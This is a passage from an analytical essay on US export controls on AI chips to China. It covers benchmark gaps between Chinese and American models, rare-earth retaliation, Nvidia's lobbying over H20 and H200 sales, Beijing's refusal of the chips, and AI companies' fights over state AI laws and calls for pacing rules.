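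The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI included tests that developers could not have seen in advance. On one of these, which involves rewriting a program in another language, V4 scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, but it chose its tests before it had the results. DeepSeek had more freedom to pick flattering ones.

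A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the leading model is. On CAISI's scale, where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that lags in months are backward-looking. They give the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, but the follower might take much longer to reach the leader's present level if it is short of chips.

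The date of the measurement matters too. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap between open and closed models widens whenever a leading company finds a new approach, such as reasoning, and narrows as others copy it. A single measurement might therefore overstate or understate how far followers usually lag.

### Why the gap cannot settle whether the controls work

A seven-month lag is compatible with controls having had a large effect or none. Suppose that training compute at the frontier grows 4.1-fold a year, as it did for notable models in the past, and that methods improve tenfold a year for both the leader and the follower. The leader's models then improve as fast as if compute alone were growing 41-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be log 10 / log 41 of a year behind, or about seven months. This would account for the gap that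 Epoch AI measured even if the follower had no advantage in methods.

Without controls, the follower might have had a third of the leader's compute. It would then have been less than four months behind, and the controls would have roughly doubled its lag. But it might have had only a tenth anyway, because American companies had more money to spend, in which case the controls added nothing to the lag. The measured gap is the same in both cases. The calculated lag also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. At threefold a year, the same tenfold shortage would mean a lag of about 11 months.

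The models in these comparisons also benefited from chips that their developers bought before a ban, rented abroad or obtained from smugglers. Their results therefore reflect controls that companies have bypassed, and are little evidence of what a well-enforced control would do. Tests of released models also understate the gap if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

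The size of the gap between American models and weaker ones matters little to a government that wants to deny a capability, because better American models do not make a weaker one less useful to an attacker. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

Developers' plans are more direct evidence of a control's effect. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and it released K3 in July 2026, so its next major model would normally be due around January 2027. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, The Business Times reports. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027 because of the November rule on remote access. These are anonymous forecasts,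 and Chinese companies may want Washington to think the rule is working, or Beijing to think they need help.

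## Cases in which controls were fought openly

Beijing, Nvidia and the large American AI companies account for most of the well-documented open fights over AI controls. This is roughly what the cost theory predicts, because each either had leverage or faced a rule that was hard to bypass.

### Rare earths against chip controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into very strong magnets. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of the metals. Its official reason was national security, but it plainly also wanted lower tariffs. By May some carmakers were short of magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week.

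The United States replied in late May by restricting chip design software. It lifted the restrictions in early July, after the two governments agreed in London to resume magnet shipments. Bypass can hardly explain that decision, because Chinese companies could not have replaced the software in five weeks.

A second round began on 29 September 2025, when BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) called this a "significant loophole".

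Ten days later China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced much broader rare-earth controls. Under its *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need Chinese permission to ship certain magnets, magnet parts and chipmaking materials to another country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. At that threshold, $10 of metal could bring a $10,000 component under the rule. The ministry would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. It also adopted a 50 per cent ownership test of its own.

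Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October controls for a year, before most of the provisions on foreign-made goods had taken effect, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for the same period. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, says that BIS acted "in return for" the Chinese delay. Another law firm, ArentFox Schiff (2025), noted that the Treasury Secretary announced the suspension, although BIS had written the rule. BIS's notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), did not claim that the subsidiaries had become safer, and it scheduled the rule to return automatically.

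Both governments have since extended their pauses to 10 January 2027, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) report. The matching dates are further evidence of an exchange.

Chinese companies already had a way around the Entity List, and the truce preserved it. Beijing therefore used open confrontation to protect a quiet bypass. The size of the loophole is uncertain. BIS expected the suspension to reduce licence applications by only 245 in a year, but one application can cover a large order, and exporters who expect a refusal may never apply.

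American buyers could sometimes bypass the Chinese controls too. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported nearly as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico in about five months as in the previous three years combined. Dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat, are harder to obtain through other countries because so few plants outside China can refine them.

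The truce eased China's export controls less than the American government suggested. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) described new general licences as the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. Global Rift reports that exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven metals controlled in April 2025. China can therefore slow the supply of these metals again without announcing a new rule.

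### Nvidia's campaign to sell the H20 and H200

Nvidia's Jensen Huang asked in person for permission to sell to China. In April 2025 NPR reported that the administration had dropped plans to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a fundraising dinner at Trump's Florida club. Any effect the dinner had was brief, because the government told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence after all.

Huang met Trump again on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government would license the H20. The meeting may have influenced the decision, but so may the talks over magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the magnet deal, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip, though in June he had denied trading chips for rare earths. Officials may have wanted to make a concession to Nvidia look like part of a bargain with China, or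 they may have been more willing to admit the bargain once it was done.

In August the government agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from Chinese sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the government never published a regulation setting out the arrangement. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 for a 25 per cent payment. This time the chips would pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China, and the government would collect the money as an import tariff rather than an export tax, a kind of regulatory arbitrage by the government itself.

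Nvidia also increased its reported federal lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to several million dollars in 2025. Its targets included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for scarce chips. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill, but BIS put a weaker version into its H200 rule. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) explains that exporters must certify that their sales will not reduce supply to American customers. IFP thought newly made H200s would probably fail that test, because making them uses memory and factory capacity that could go into better chips for Americans.

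Chinese buyers did not have to wait for these decisions, because smuggling continued during the H20 ban and renting chips abroad remained lawful. Nvidia had more reason than its customers to fight the controls, because it earned nothing extra when a Chinese developer bought a Huawei chip or a smuggler resold a server.

### Beijing refuses the chips

Soon after the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, Beijing began to discourage companies from buying it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a back door that would let someone track it or switch it off remotely. Nvidia denied that it did. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips to curb smuggling. Those calls gave Beijing a public reason to refuse lawful sales.

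This was a large supply to turn away. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, had projected that H20s and a similar chip would make up about 40 per cent of China's AI accelerators by the end of 2025. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to late October.

Beijing treated the H200 much the same way. Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million by January 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. According to IFP, Nvidia made another 250,000, then stopped production in March while it waited for Chinese import approval. In July, Beijing told leading AI companies that they could apply for a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). A few days later, an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had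 arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each had an American licence for up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* attributes the partial approval to pressure from ByteDance and warns that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many chips. Chinese companies evidently lobby against their own government's controls as well.

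The often-quoted figure of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong comes from two anonymous sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the $27,000 each that Chinese buyers reportedly agreed to pay, those chips would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to 25 October, or roughly 90,000 chips at that price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or 600,000 is too high.

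Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips without giving up on self-sufficiency. Bypass probably made it easier for Beijing to restrict imports, because keeping H200s out of the mainland did less harm to ByteDance and Alibaba while they could rent better Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The American rule on remote access gives a chance to test this. If Beijing starts approving large imports after February 2027, when the rule's grace period for existing rentals ends, the rentals probably helped make its earlier refusals easier.

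### AI companies against AI laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and to be able to shut those models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

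Like the later SB 53, SB 1047 would still have applied to a company that left California, so companies had more reason to lobby than to move. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing it was partly about bypass, however. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public false confidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties, so companies had weakened the rule without getting rid of it.

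They also asked the federal government to override state laws, a step known as preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Another attempt, through the defence bill, failed that December. Trump then signed an executive order, which could not repeal state laws but directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that had them.

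Companies and investors put a lot of money into this fight. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national regulation, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up separate funds for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

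Lawsuits have played a smaller part. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it exposed trade secrets and compelled speech. No frontier developer seems to have brought a comparable challenge to the training thresholds in SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. Those rules require little that the large companies were not already doing, and a lawsuit would open their safety practices to scrutiny by judges and journalists.

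### Developers who asked for limits

In 2026 some of the same companies asked for binding rules. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July urging the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call.

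Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block dangerous training. It also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Brockman had already helped pay for the campaign against strict state laws. His two positions are compatible if he mainly objected to having fifty sets of rules.

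David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The economist George Stigler made the classic version of this argument in 1971, claiming that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Some of Amodei's proposals could do that. If testing and resident evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half. An exemption for small developers would remove much of the larger companies' advantage. The waiting period is harder to explain as capture, since it would mostly delay the companies with the strongest models.

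Another explanation is that no developer wants to slow down alone. A company that believes the race is dangerous may keep racing but welcome a rule that also binds its competitors. Such a rule is much less useful to the company if competitors can get round it. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring models by perplexity, or how well they predict text. In December, before there was any rule to bypass, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that developers could easily game this measure and that it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning instead.

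It is too early to say how sincere these requests are, because Congress has not passed a binding limit. Company leaders can safely support a law they expect to fail. Better evidence would be whether they keep supporting a bill once it has a date, a penalty and a good chance of passing.

### Bargaining or leakage?

On one reading of these cases, bargaining weakened the controls more than leaks did. The timing supports this for the affiliates rule, which was explicitly traded away after 42 days. The H20 reversal came weeks after the magnet agreement, and two cabinet members linked them. Smuggling and substitution had been growing for years, so they explain less well why the controls were loosened when they were.

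In terms of computing power, bargaining has so far done more to the rules than to the supply of chips:

| Source of compute for China | H100e |
|---|---|
| H200 exports the January 2026 rule could permit (IFP) | 787,000–1 million |
| H200 sales in the quarter to October 2026, at $27,000 each | about 90,000 |
| Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's median) | 660,000 |
| Chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk's central estimate) | 1,026,000 |

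The H200 rule could have let more computing power into China than smuggling had brought in over the previous two years. It did not, mainly because Beijing limited imports. A deal can therefore formally remove a control while smuggling still supplies most of the chips.

The other reading is that bypass made the controls look futile and therefore easier to give up. Officials' stated reasons often fit this. In August 2025 Trump called the H20 obsolete and said Huawei already had a similar chip. When he approved the H200, he complained that the old policy had made American companies spend billions on weakened products for China, referring to the chips Nvidia had redesigned to stay within the limits. Bloomberg reported that Huawei's progress had also influenced the decision. Chatham House makes a version of the argument, citing DeepSeek's efficient models and the phone Huawei released in 2023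 despite American controls.

The argument that controls are futile can persuade people even when bypass is small. Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's, but officials who wanted to sell chips, or to trade the controls for something else, had a motive to describe Huawei as a closer competitor than it was.

Smuggling and substitution also push policy in different directions. In May 2025 Huang argued that the controls had failed because Chinese rivals were taking Nvidia's market, but he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips. Sacks played down smuggling too, saying that AI servers are too big and heavy to hide. Both men could have used leaks as an argument for lifting the controls, but they probably saw that evidence of smuggling leads to calls for tracking and stricter licences. Congress responded to such evidence with the Chip Security Act, and BIS tightened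 its rules during the Megaspeed scandal. Substitution is a more useful argument for campaigners against controls, as foreign encryption programs were in the 1990s, because stricter enforcement against smugglers does nothing to stop a rival's product.

In the bargaining, the American government relaxed controls on older chips, for which China had partial substitutes, but kept them on Nvidia's best chips and on EUV machines. This fits the second reading, since the controls it kept were the ones with the fewest ways round them. The result would have been the same if officials had simply kept the controls they valued most. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need records of which controls China asked to have relaxed and what each side thought they were worth.

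Bargaining also failed to prevent the largest tightening of 2026. The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. China did not immediately cut off minerals, and within days it extended another pause, on restrictions covering gallium, germanium and antimony, to 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). The short extensions leave Beijing free to retaliate early in the new year, when developers' rental contracts will also be coming under the rule.

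The evidence favours combining the two readings. China's control of rare earths best explains when the United States made concessions, while the existence of substitutes helps explain which controls it was willing to concede. Bypass could make confrontation easier in both countries by giving Nvidia an argument to use in Washington and giving Beijing enough computing power to refuse what the United States offered.

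These cases make confrontation look more common than it is. A lawsuit, a veto or a summit produces public documents, whereas smugglers try to leave none and cloud companies keep their customers' records private. If researchers found 20 open disputes and 20 smuggling schemes, confrontation would seem to account for half of the total. But if they had found every dispute and only a quarter of the schemes, it would actually account for a fifth, or 20 cases of 100. Counting lawful rentals and redesigned chips as bypassing would lower that share further. Some confrontation is hidden too, since companies lobby in private and governments make threats that they never publish, but a successful campaign to change a public rule usually becomes public, while smuggling can succeed without ever being discovered.
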